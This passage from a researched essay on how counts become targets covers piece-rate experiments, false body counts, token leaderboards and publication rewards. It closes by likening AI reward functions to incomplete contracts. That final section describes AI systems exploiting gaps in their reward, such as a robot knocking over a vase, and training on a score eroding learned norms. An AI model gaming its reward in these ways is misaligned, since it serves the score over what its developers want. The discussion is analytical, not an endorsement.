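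In November the court gave restorative penalties to five more army commanders for crimes against 35 victims, according to Europa Press' *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026). Pulzo's *JEP actualiza cifra de víctimas de falsos positivos en Colombia* (2026) reports that the court has also named ten retired generals among those most responsible. A retired general may have been a colonel when the killings happened, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the findings about colonels. One general whom prosecutors arrested had commanded his brigade as a colonel.

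### Who checked, and what they stood to gain

| Count | Who could check it | What a higher count meant for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fragments, if the story is true | Von Koenigswald, who was buying them | A larger bill |
| Tokens in an AI answer | The provider | More revenue |
| Accounts at Wells Fargo | Managers, up to the head of the division | Better evaluations and, for the head, more pay |
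| Guerrillas killed in Colombia | Brigade commanders | A better chance of promotion |
| The same killings | Local prosecutors and judges | No direct reward |

An honest checker isn't enough to prevent splitting. Von Koenigswald had every reason to check, but each fragment was real, and his offer gave him no grounds to refuse it. He needed to define more carefully what he would pay for, for example by setting a price that rose with the size of the piece. An honest checker is much more useful against fabrication, because a forged account or a planted weapon is false however the buyer defines the item.

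That checker also needs the power to act. Wells Fargo's investigators recognised the problem early, but they reported it to executives whose success depended on the count. A Soviet statistical official described a similar weakness in 1989, saying that action against false output reports focused on petty targets and eased off as enterprises became more important.

Colombia's judges gained nothing from the body count, but officers sometimes corrupted or obstructed them. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts this, because an officer who benefits from false reports usually also benefits from weaker courts. They found that complaints about the judiciary rose where colonels commanded more of the brigades, relative to other places. A principal who relies on an independent checker therefore has to consider whether the reward gives agents a reason to undermine it.

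In one Colombian brigade, a colonel set killing quotas and wanted his unit to rank first in guerrillas killed. The general who replaced him investigated the reports and dismissed an officer who later confessed to 57 false positives. The brigade's reported killings fell from 181 a year to 60.

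## What experiments on piece rates have found

The schemes that led to the rat farms, the fake bank accounts and the murders in Colombia became well known because they went so badly wrong. Piece rates that work get little attention. If a thousand employers paid by the count and twenty of them ended up like Wells Fargo, most people would hear only about the twenty. The famous failures show how paying by the count can go wrong, but they are poor evidence of how often it does.

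In field experiments on piece rates, researchers pick an ordinary workplace before they know what will happen there, change how the workers earn their pay, and compare the results. Output went up by a useful amount in most of these studies, but the results for quality are much more mixed.

### Windshields and trees

The best-known evidence in favour of piece rates comes from Safelite, the largest installer of car windshields in the United States. In 1994 and 1995 the company moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate of about $20 per windshield, with a guaranteed minimum of about $11 an hour. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (1996) used company records to follow more than 3,000 installers through the change.

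The windshield installers in Lazear's study fitted an average of 2.69 windshields a day on hourly wages and 3.23 on piece rates. After adjusting for the month and year, since storms and long drives break more glass, Lazear found that output per worker was 36% higher under piece rates. When he compared each installer only with their own earlier months, the gain was 20%, so the incentive accounts for about five-ninths of the total increase.

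Most of the remaining gain came from changes in who joined and left the company. An hourly wage pays a fast installer no more than a slow one, so the fast ones stood to benefit most from the change. After the switch, they became less likely to leave relative to slower colleagues, and the company could attract more fast workers. Lazear thinks a little of the gain may also reflect the order in which Safelite moved people to the new plan.

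The published version, Lazear (2000), reports a total gain in output of 44%. This is probably almost the same result as the earlier 36%, which is a difference between logarithms, since a difference of 0.36 corresponds to a rise of about 43%. Profits also rose. A typical installer's pay rose by just under 10%, about half of the gain in that person's output.

Rushed work at Safelite could easily have left windshields leaking or broken, but most bad jobs showed up quickly, and the company knew who had done them. The installer had to redo the job unpaid, and pay for the new glass, before taking on any more paid work. If the glass cost $100 and the lost hour another $20, an installer would have to fit six extra windshields to make up for one that broke. Under another system the company used, a randomly chosen colleague in the same shop did the repair unpaid, and coworkers soon complained to anyone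 who caused too many repairs.

The 1996 paper does not count faulty jobs before and after the switch, so it is better evidence about output than about quality. The installers also had plenty of spare time, so they could fit more windshields without rushing. In a business-school case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, the chief executive, John Barlow, points out that fitting a windshield takes an hour, not counting travel, and asks what people were doing for the rest of an eight-hour shift if they spent only two and a half hours fitting them.

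Lazear warned against concluding that every firm should switch to piece rates. Windshield installations are easy to count, and a bad one is easy to trace to the worker who did it. He expected firms without those advantages to keep paying by the hour. Successful piece rates are therefore a selected sample, because employers mostly adopt them where they are likely to work.

Safelite did not decide at random who moved to the new plan or when. Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, ran a small randomised experiment at a tree-planting firm in British Columbia. Nine men who were normally paid per tree worked half their days at a piece rate and half for a fixed wage, on the same blocks of land. To keep the experiment secret, the firm told them it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

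In one experiment, tree planters averaged 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages, a gain of about 20%. The gain varied with the ground, from 8% on one block to more than 30% on another. The firm checked the planting, as it always did, and found no difference in quality between the two kinds of pay.

Planting the extra trees seems to have tired the planters. In *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, Harry Paarsch and Bruce Shearer compared planters' output over runs of consecutive working days. Planters on piece rates still planted more on average, but their output fell by 3% to 5% as the run went on, while the output of those on fixed wages held steady. An experiment that lasts a day or two would probably miss this decline.

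### A secret inspection in five Chinese factories

Safelite and the tree-planting firm could both trace bad work to the person who did it. The multitask model predicts that quality will suffer when the principal can't observe it. This prediction is hard to test because the researcher has to observe quality that the principal can't.

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues ran nine sessions between 2009 and 2012 at five companies in Fujian, in south-eastern China. The 126 workers packed wall clocks, assembled alarm devices and did other simple jobs. The factories recorded each worker's hourly output. But they checked the quality of no more than 5% of the items and didn't record who had made those, so the researchers hired secret inspectors.

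The inspectors checked every item, either after hours or well away from the workers, and recorded whose work it was. The defect rate was the number of mistakes a worker made divided by the number the worker could have made. A worker packing an alarm, for example, could make a mistake with the circuit, the label or the instruction sheet.

Each session had three rounds, usually a day each:

1. The researchers recorded output and defects with nothing changed. This was the baseline.
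2. A random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every item above an hourly target. The other half, the control group, received a letter that only thanked them for their hard work.
3. The two halves swapped.

The targets were on average 24% above normal output. Workers reached them in about 12% of hours at baseline and 58% of hours with the bonus. The bonus added about 40% to a worker's base pay. In one session, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for each clock part above 700 an hour.

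Workers at three of the companies normally earned a flat hourly wage, and those at the other two a piece rate. The table compares the bonus round with the control round for each group, using 2,272 hourly observations in all.

| | Change in output | Change in defect rate | Average defect rate: baseline | Control | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 126 workers | +16.2% | +72.4% | 0.88% | 1.23% | 1.63% |
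| 64 on flat wages | +29.0% | +97.0% | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| 62 on piece rates | +3.7% | No significant change | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% |

As the model predicts, the workers on flat wages produced much more of what the bonus paid for and made more mistakes. The average defect rate rose from 2.37% to 3.16%, an increase of a third, which is much smaller than the 97% increase given for the defect rate.

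The two figures differ because Hong and colleagues analysed the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they first added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, for a worker with 500 chances to make a mistake, going from no mistakes to one counts about four times as much as going from one to ten. They report that adding other small numbers, or using the plain defect rate, leads to the same conclusion. The 97% is still better evidence that quality fell than of how far it fell. In the simple averages for all workers, the difference between the bonus and control rounds is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06).

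In a factory job with one possible mistake per item, these results would mean that flat-wage workers who made 1,000 items in the control round, about 24 of them defective, would make about 1,310 in the same time in the bonus round, about 41 of them defective. The factory would get about 292 more good items and 18 more bad ones. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it would lose only if each extra bad item did more than about 16 times as much harm as a good one did good. A badly packed wall clock is unlikely to do that much harm, but a burglar alarm that never goes off could well do so.

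Hong and colleagues also found that output minus defects rose. Their scheme probably raised the labour cost of each item, since it increased pay by about 40% and output by only about 16%, but they weren't trying to design a profitable scheme.

The numbers differ in other versions of the paper. Hong and colleagues (2013) give 25.6% for output and 61.3% for defects because they compare the bonus round with the baseline instead of the control round. In the published article, Hong and colleagues (2018) again find that quality fell by a statistically significant amount only among workers on flat wages.

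The thank-you letter raised the output of flat-wage workers by about 21% over the baseline, a surprisingly large effect. After allowing for differences between workers, Hong and colleagues found no increase in defects. These workers could therefore speed up without becoming careless, but they became careless when paid to work even faster.

### Why the piece-rate workers made no more mistakes

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers who already earned a piece rate were working nearly as fast as they could. A bonus could hardly make them faster, so they had little to gain by cutting corners. This explanation fits the small rise in output, but there are two reasons to be careful with it.

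The multitask model predicts that an existing piece rate would have lowered quality before the experiment began. The experiment could not detect this because it compared a piece rate plus a bonus with a piece rate alone. Workers who already skip every step they can will not skip more for an extra 0.2 yuan. However, the piece-rate workers had a very low defect rate at baseline, about a fourteenth of the flat-wage workers' rate, which makes serious earlier damage less likely.

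However, the two groups did different jobs. Three of the four piece-rate sessions took place at the same company, where workers wedged components into clocks, and mistakes may be rare in that job. Hong and colleagues assigned the bonus at random but could not randomize the type of base pay, so the contrast between the groups is much weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus within each group.

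The bonus was also a one-off. Workers who expect an offer to end tomorrow have good reason to earn as much as they can today, and little reason to worry about complaints that will arrive next month. A permanent bonus might therefore do less harm to quality, though it might do more once workers have had time to learn which steps nobody checks.

### When the employer can see bad work

Before the secret inspections, most researchers who had looked for a loss of quality had found little or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because the workers in those studies usually knew that their employer could see the quality of their work. Most of them wanted to keep their jobs, so they had a reason to work carefully even if their pay didn't depend on it.

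Some of the support for this comes from earlier work at one of the same factories. Tanjim Hossain and John List offered quantity bonuses for tasks where managers could observe quality, and found no sign that workers traded quality for quantity. The comparison is useful because the employer was the same.

An experiment with academic referees gives a neater test because the same people did some work under their names and some anonymously. Raj Chetty, Emmanuel Saez and Laszlo Sandor paid referees at an economics journal to submit their reports before a deadline, and the reports came in much faster. According to Hong and colleagues, the referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their comments to the authors, who didn't know their names, became slightly shorter.

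The lettuce farm experiment in *The Role of Communication of Performance Schemes* (Englmaier, Roider and Sunde, 2014) is a less convincing example than it first appears. Harvest teams at a large European grower already earned a piece rate, lost money for poor quality and could win daily prizes for good quality. The researchers didn't change the pay, but made sure that randomly selected teams knew the day's piece rate and posted it on the harvesting machine.

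Output rose by 3.3% to 3.8%, mainly because managers moved more people to cutting. Quality fell by 2.4% to 5.4%, but the fall was not statistically significant. In an earlier version, Englmaier and colleagues stated that the reminder reduced quality, while the abstract of the article published in 2017 mentions effects only on quantity and managers' pay. Since the farm measured quality less precisely than quantity, and the estimated fall was about as large as the gain in output, the experiment is weak evidence that quality did not fall.

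The studies with the clearest figures fit the explanation fairly well.

| Workers | Could the employer trace bad work? | Was there room to speed up? | Output | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windshield installers | Yes | A lot | Up 20% for the same person | Not counted in the 1996 paper |
| Tree planters | Yes | Yes, on fixed wages | Up about 20% | No difference |
| Factory workers on flat wages | No | Yes | Up 29% | Worse |
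| Factory workers on piece rates | No | Little | Up 3.7% | No significant change |
| Lettuce teams | Yes | Some | Up 3% to 4% | Possibly worse |

Quality clearly fell only where the employer couldn't see it and the workers had room to speed up. But that result comes from 64 people at three companies, so a few contrary findings could overturn the pattern.

A few studies don't fit the prediction that piece rates lower the quality of work. In an experiment by Omar Al-Ubaydli and co-authors, people on a piece rate did better work than people on a flat wage. Hossain and Li found that workers who received a generous piece rate improved the quality of their work, although their pay didn't depend on it. They seem to have been returning a favour. According to Hong and colleagues, some studies in this area used temporary or irregular workers, so the results may not carry over to a permanent workforce.

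Observational studies of existing pay schemes more often find harm. Hong and colleagues list five that give some support to the multitask prediction, including one on bus drivers and one on nursing homes. A sixth, on medical care in the United States, found no noticeable effect on either the care that earned the bonus or the care that didn't. These tallies don't give a general failure rate for piece rates, because the workplaces were not a random sample, but they do suggest that an obvious loss of quality is far from inevitable.

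### Teachers and test scores

Economists have also run large experiments on paying teachers for test scores. The most encouraging took place in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) compared a random group of schools whose teachers could earn bonuses with schools whose teachers could not. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. A gain of 0.27 standard deviations would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 61st.

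Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and in subjects that earned the teachers no bonus, which suggests that the teachers did more than drill their pupils for the test. The bonus schools also did better than schools given extra resources of similar value. Muralidharan (2011), in *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay*, reports that pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the scheme for individual teachers were ahead by 0.54 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.35 in language.

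Visibility and spare effort don't fully explain this result, because the subjects without bonuses improved instead of holding steady. It looks more like the case in which work on one task improves work on another. For instance, a teacher who prepares properly for one class may well do so for the next.

*Teacher Incentives* (2010), by Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer, reports a less encouraging result from Kenya, where teachers in some schools could win prizes for their pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams that decided the prizes but not on other exams. Teachers held more exam-preparation classes, but they didn't turn up more often or set more homework. Hong and colleagues reasonably count the scheme among those that did no harm to unrewarded outcomes, but a sponsor who wanted children to learn more had paid mainly for exam practice.

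The content of the tests may explain part of the difference. The Indian tests included conceptual questions, which children are hard to coach on without teaching them the subject. In Baker's terms, the angle between the measure and the value may have been smaller. But the two countries' schools differ in many other ways, and neither experiment varied the test.

The effect can also depend on the agent. Roland Fryer and Richard Holden studied a scheme that paid pupils, rather than teachers, for doing well academically. Hong and colleagues report that low-achieving pupils in the scheme shifted effort away from unrewarded work, while high-achieving pupils did not. An average over the whole class could hide the harm to the low-achieving pupils.

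Cheating is easier to find in large sets of ordinary test results than in these experiments, none of which was mainly about it. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt examined tests from Chicago's elementary schools, where a school could face penalties for poor scores. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and where suspiciously many pupils gave the same string of answers. They estimated that a teacher or administrator cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year, and that cheating increased when the incentives became slightly stronger. The true share may be higher, because a teacher who changed only a few answers would have been hard to detect.

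## Why organisations keep using counts

V. F. Ridgway described the side effects of performance measures in 1956, and many managers now know Goodhart's law. Most still use counts, often rightly, because a count of windshields or trees works well enough. But organisations also keep counts that their own managers consider faulty. The models described so far can't easily explain this, because the principal in them wants only the most value for the money.

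### Principals who are also agents

The pothole contractor deals with the city's head of streets, who reports to the mayor, who answers to the voters. The head of streets is therefore the contractor's principal and the mayor's agent.

Suppose the head of streets pays 6 per hole, as in the earlier table for competing tasks. The contractor then fills 14 holes a week with repairs that last two months. This is worth less to the city than the 6 holes a week, with repairs that last six months, that it would get for a fixed wage. A head of streets who cared only about the long-term condition of the streets would switch to the fixed wage.

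The mayor, however, sees the weekly count, which would drop from 14 to 6. The streets would also get worse at first. For two months the old, bad repairs would keep failing at 14 a week while the contractor made only 6 new ones. The number of repairs still holding would fall by more than half and take nearly five months from the change to return to its starting level. A head of streets whose budget comes up for renewal in three months has a good reason to leave the contract alone.

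Even after a year, the mayor might not know whether the switch had worked, because a mild winter or a water company digging up the main road could also have affected the results. But the count is ready every Friday and clearly measures one contractor's work.

A supervisor who judged repairs by eye might assess them better than a clerk who counts them, but would have to justify the result to a contractor who was paid less than a rival. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that officials rely on numbers most when they are distrusted by outsiders: "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide." Because a count applies the same measure to every contractor, it protects the supervisor from charges of favouritism even if it measures the wrong thing.

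People who dislike a measure usually find it easier to leave or comply than to fight it. Safelite's piece rates changed who stayed with the company, which helped because the count was a good one. With a bad count, the same process would leave an organisation with people who are good at raising the count. Some of them will presumably be promoted to jobs where they decide whether to keep it.

### Token leaderboards

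In the first half of 2026, several large technology companies measured how much AI their employees used, usually by counting tokens. AI companies bill by the token, so a higher count generally meant a higher bill for the employer.

The companies wanted staff to try the new AI tools. Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, quotes the analyst Gil Luria, who thinks most people won't change how they work without an incentive. But the companies couldn't easily tell what the tools achieved. Huxiu's *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), an essay from a Chinese business site, gives the example of a software feature that is ready a few days early, which may have been because AI sped up the work or because the feature was simpler than usual. Token use is much easier to measure, because the computer records it automatically.

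Meta's best-known leaderboard was an employee's own project. The news site The Information reported on 6 April that the employee had used company data to build a page called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's AI model Claude. The page covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) repeats The Information's figures of more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days for the whole company and 281 billion for the top user.

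That user used more than 100,000 tokens a second, day and night, about 400 times the company average. Nobody could read that much text, so unattended AI agents presumably accounted for most of it.

Estimates of what the tokens cost depend on the assumed price per token. At $5 per million tokens, Munis estimates that the top user's tokens cost more than $1.4 million. The whole company's would cost about $300 million at that price. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates the company's total at $900 million, which implies a price of about $15 per million, but thinks discounts could have reduced Meta's bill to somewhere above $100 million. These dollar figures are outsiders' estimates based on token counts from Meta's data.

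Engineers at Meta told Gergely that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They said people at the top of the leaderboard produced throwaway work, which was clear from their prompts. One also blamed some outages on carelessly generated code.

Claudeonomics came down two days after The Information's report. The closing notice gave the reason that its data had been shared outside the company, and Meta told Munis that the employee had removed the page without being asked to by the company. Gergely wonders whether Meta had realised how wasteful the incentive was. Meta also had an official dashboard of token use for software engineers, so closing the page did not mean that the company had stopped counting.

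One long-serving engineer suspected that Meta wanted heavy AI use, whatever it produced, because records of people working with AI could help train its next coding model. If so, the tokens that looked wasted had some value to Meta. But this is one person's guess, and throwaway projects would make rather poor training data.

### Staying off the bottom of the list

Some employees inflated their totals just to avoid looking bad. A fairly new engineer at Microsoft, which had its own token dashboard, told Gergely about three ways of doing this:

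- asking AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, although this took ten times as long as looking them up
- having AI build a trial version of a feature that the engineer had no plans to work on, and throwing it away
- giving the AI jobs that the engineer could have done much faster by hand

At Salesforce, a program on employees' computers showed how much they had spent on AI and the minimum the company expected them to spend, and it updated every 15 minutes. In one week in the spring, that minimum was $100 for one coding tool and $70 for another. A second program let employees look up what their colleagues had spent, and many used it to aim for slightly more than the average.

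Aiming above the previous average can push the count up indefinitely. If everyone aims for 10% more than last month's average, the average doubles in a little over seven months, even if nobody wants to come first or has found a new use for AI. The same thing happened more slowly at Wells Fargo, where fake accounts raised the next year's targets.

Amazon wanted at least four in five of its developers to use AI every week, and early in 2026 it began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. The Financial Times reported on 12 May that employees were automating unnecessary tasks to raise their totals. The newspaper, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Employees Are 'Tokenmaxxing' Due To Pressure To Use AI Tools* (2026), adds that Amazon had told staff it would not use the statistics in performance evaluations, but several employees believed managers were looking at them anyway.

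Even a slight suspicion that managers use the figures can be enough to make an engineer inflate them. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that managers use the figures, that a low total would then raise the chance of losing the job by five percentage points, and that losing it would cost $100,000. Avoiding a low total is then worth $500 to the engineer. Setting an AI agent to work on something pointless takes a few minutes, and the company pays for the tokens. To remove the incentive, Amazon would have to convince its staff that there was almost no chance of managers using the figures, which is hard while managers can see them.

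Kirorank, one of Amazon's leaderboards, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) reports that heavy users earned internal badges known as PhoneTool awards. Some employees admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb the rankings, including one who cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough.

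By early June, Amazon had closed Kirorank. The official announcement said the leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but staff who spoke to 404 Media suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. According to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that the dashboard was well intended but had created extra costs, and asked them not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI". A spokesperson quoted in the Miami Herald called Kirorank an informal tracker that a group of employees had created.

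Neither Claudeonomics nor Kirorank paid anybody by the token. Both companies described them as employees' own projects, and Amazon denied that it had ever wanted usage for its own sake. Employees still responded much as if they were on a piece rate, because a public ranking offers status and they worried about their jobs. This makes a count harder to reform, because Amazon had no payment to cancel, unlike a city that pays $100 per pothole.

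### Amazon keeps the count

In October, Amazon revised its guidance for software engineers. In the accompanying memo, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), Amazon's senior engineers say that they would prefer to measure long-term outcomes, but that these can arrive late and are hard to measure and to separate from other trends. Amazon has therefore sometimes counted tokens, adoption of AI tools, code changes and code reviews instead. The engineers call these metrics "deeply flawed" and warn that treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated.

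They nevertheless think it appropriate to go on using them with care. Human Resources Director's *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026) reports the advice to managers, who should look at two groups:

- the 10th percentile of AI adoption, to understand why those teams aren't using AI effectively
- the 90th percentile, to check whether heavy use is producing matching gains in delivery

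The second check is useful because an engineer who wastes tokens will have produced no work with them. Amazon has also adopted a measure it calls "normalised deployments", which tracks how many engineers regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token total, provided someone checks that the code is useful.

The main argument for keeping the metrics is that they correlate well with "the outputs that matter". But a team with a good manager and an interesting project may both use more AI and deliver more, even if the AI isn't responsible. Baker's analysis also applies, because a past correlation is a poor guide to what happens when people raise the count on purpose.

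The memo encourages engineers to report when AI doesn't help with their work, calling this "a finding, not a failing". But somebody will always be in the bottom tenth for AI use, however much everyone uses it, and an engineer who reports that the tools don't help is likely to be there. Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI, notes in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* that negative findings are welcomed but opt-outs are counted. Neely expects staff to keep their negative findings private if adoption affects their careers, and their leaders to run the programme on filtered evidence.

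Amazon's leaders also have principals, the company's investors. Roytburg points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are heavily invested in the technology they want their staff to use, and that the large technology companies are telling investors that customers take up new AI chips as fast as the companies install them. High internal use is consistent with that claim, but it is unlikely to be the main source of demand, and Luria doubted that these companies accounted for a disproportionate share of AI sales.

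Shopify seems to have had less trouble. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he asks the heaviest users what they are doing, and that the company can cut off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps. Shopify has caught runaway agents and found bugs this way. Thawar was describing his own system, so he had reason to present it favourably. A company can also prevent wasted tokens and still get poor work from the tokens people use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive complained in September of "slop grenades", his name for AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with extra work.

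### The Meta lawsuit

In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 employees due to lose their jobs sued Meta anonymously. According to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*, they allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly by using token dashboards, keystroke records and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. All 26 had taken protected leave. They argue that employees on medical or family leave cannot build up such scores, and that Meta made no allowance for this.

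Meta denies the allegations. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a declaration in which a Meta director told the court that business leaders had made the selections using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings and tenure, and that AI had made none of them. As Sellers describes it, the declaration doesn't settle whether anyone's use of AI had affected the earlier ratings.

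The judge, William Orrick, refused to halt the dismissals. He found that the case raised serious questions but did not find that the employees were likely to win. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* (2026) quotes him on their main difficulty: "they were not in the rooms where it happened." The employees had also signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, so the public may never learn whether token counts influenced the dismissals.

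Even a false allegation could affect how people behave, because an engineer elsewhere who reads about the case has reason to raise that 10% estimate.

### Australia's funding formula

Publication counts have lasted much longer than token counts, and researchers still disagree about the harm they do. In the 1990s the Australian government began distributing part of its research funding to universities by a formula that included their publication counts. An article in a leading journal earned no more than one in an obscure journal. Many universities then used similar counts to divide money internally, so vice-chancellors and heads of department could pass a policy for institutions on to individual researchers.

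Linda Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that the country's share of papers in a major international index had grown by 25% in a decade, mainly in weaker journals. Meanwhile, Australia fell from sixth to tenth of 11 countries in citations per paper. After considering other explanations and comparing two universities that had managed research differently, Butler concluded that the main cause of the increase was a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on the number of papers and hardly anyone looked at their quality.

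Butler's study became a standard example of a count that backfired. Then Peter van den Besselaar, Ulf Heyman and Ulf Sandström (2017) repeated the analysis with longer runs of data in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* They found that Australia's share of papers and the citation impact of its research had improved after the policy. They also had trouble finding the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data, and concluded that any effect the funding had on quality was positive.

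The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies alongside the paper. Butler replied that its authors had misunderstood the Australian context. Diana Hicks discussed how hard it is to decide in which year the effects of such a policy should begin. Universities may respond before any money moves, papers take time to write and publish, and citations take years to accumulate. The choice of year matters because the fall from sixth place to tenth happened between 1988 and 1993, before publication counts had much influence on national funding. This timing weakens the case for blaming the formula alone, but it weakens Butler's broader claim about evaluation less.

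Jochen Gläser called his comment "A fight on epistemological quicksand", which seems fair. Australia's universities were changing in many other ways at the time, and there was no version of the country without the policy to compare them with. Neither improvement nor decline after a policy proves that the policy caused it.

A fall in average citations would also be ambiguous. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers that receive 10 citations each, and a new formula leads its researchers to write 25 more that receive 4 each. The average falls from 10 to 8.8, but total citations rise from 1,000 to 1,100. Whether the country has lost anything depends on what the researchers would have done otherwise. If they would have written 15 papers that received 10 citations each, the country has lost 50 citations.

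Norway's formula, by comparison, gave more credit for publishing in more prestigious outlets. Jesper Schneider, Kaare Aagaard and Carter Bloch (2016) found that Norwegian output increased while citation impact stayed about the same. This is mild evidence that a count does less harm when it gives some weight to quality, though the Australian case no longer seems strong enough to show that a plain count lowers quality.

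The Australian government dropped publications from its funding formula in 2017, about 14 years after Butler's article. During those years it had a figure that every university could report and an auditor could check, and no equally convenient replacement.

### China's cash rewards

Chinese universities went further and paid researchers directly. Wei Quan, Bikun Chen and Fei Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected the reward policies of 100 universities. They trace the practice to the physics department at Nanjing University, which began paying about $25 a paper around 1990. Nanjing then led the country in internationally indexed papers for several years, and other universities copied the practice.

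By 2016, the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was almost $44,000, while one in *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal with a much higher acceptance rate, earned a little under $1,000. The rewards were still based on a count of papers, but with a rough adjustment for quality. Most researchers could realistically expect only the smaller rewards. Quan and colleagues describe a professor at Heilongjiang University who published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal in five years and collected more than half of the university's cash rewards.

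The large prizes did not reliably produce better papers either. In *Changing Incentives to Publish* (2011), Chiara Franzoni, Giuseppe Scellato and Paula Stephan studied submissions to *Science* from many countries. Cash bonuses were associated with more submissions but not with more acceptances, so much of the extra work fell on editors and referees.

In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities to stop rewarding individuals and departments directly for papers in the Science Citation Index, the usual basis for cash rewards. They also told universities to stop using the number of these papers as the main test for hiring and promotion, and to have experts judge a few representative works instead.

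China's output of indexed papers kept growing after the restriction, but so did research spending, so the restriction may still have had an effect. Nobody knows how many papers there would have been without it. Retractions also rose sharply. Journals issued more than 17,000 retraction notices for papers with Chinese co-authors between 2021 and early 2024, when the education ministry ordered a national review. Many of these retractions reflect earlier incentives or a publisher's decision to clear out old fraud, so the number is a poor measure of how researchers behaved after the reform.

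In *Research misconduct in China* (2024), Xinqu Zhang and Peng Wang help explain why the pressure continued. They interviewed scientists at three elite universities that were competing for status and funding under a national programme. The universities turned that competition into publication targets for their staff, and some scientists said they had felt forced into misconduct to keep their jobs. The ministries could fairly easily forbid a bonus of $1,000 per paper, but a dean whose university still needed papers to keep its place in the programme could ask for them without offering a bonus.

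## AI systems as agents: what carries over from economics

AI developers face much the same problem as the city with its potholes. They want something hard to measure, such as helpful answers or well-made software, but they train their systems on something a computer can score. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a reward function scores the system's many attempts at a task, and an algorithm then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score might be the number of tests a program passes, or another model's prediction of which answer a person would prefer.

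| Role | Pothole contract | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The city | The developer |
| Agent | The contractor | The trained system |
| Contract | $100 for each filled hole | The reward function |
| Measure | The number of filled holes | The score |
| Value | Smooth streets | What the developer wants the system to do |

### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every situation, so that the agent's interests always matched the principal's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that such a contract is normally impossible to write. A buyer who offers $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, or to insist on delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, but the contract covers neither case.

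Contracts have gaps because people can't think of everything, extra clauses take time and money to write, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers can't foresee every situation, careful engineering is expensive, and nobody yet knows how to build a working reward for some goals. Some gaps are deliberate, since the people who write contracts or reward functions may plan to revise them once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

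The multitask model applies quite directly. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the developer may have to weaken the reward for speed so that the less reliable reward for cooperation has some effect.

Human contracts also rely heavily on laws and social norms to cover what they leave out. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase is in the way. The worker walks around it, because breaking it might mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. A robot with the same terms as its reward function would knock the vase over. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible is not a general solution, because if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, delivering them matters more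 than the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think AI systems will need some way of consulting human norms to fill such gaps.

This work predates the wide use of large language models. Developers now train models on huge amounts of human writing before scoring them, so a current model probably starts out with many of the implied terms that the robot lacked. Training on a score could still weaken those terms if ignoring them raises the score.

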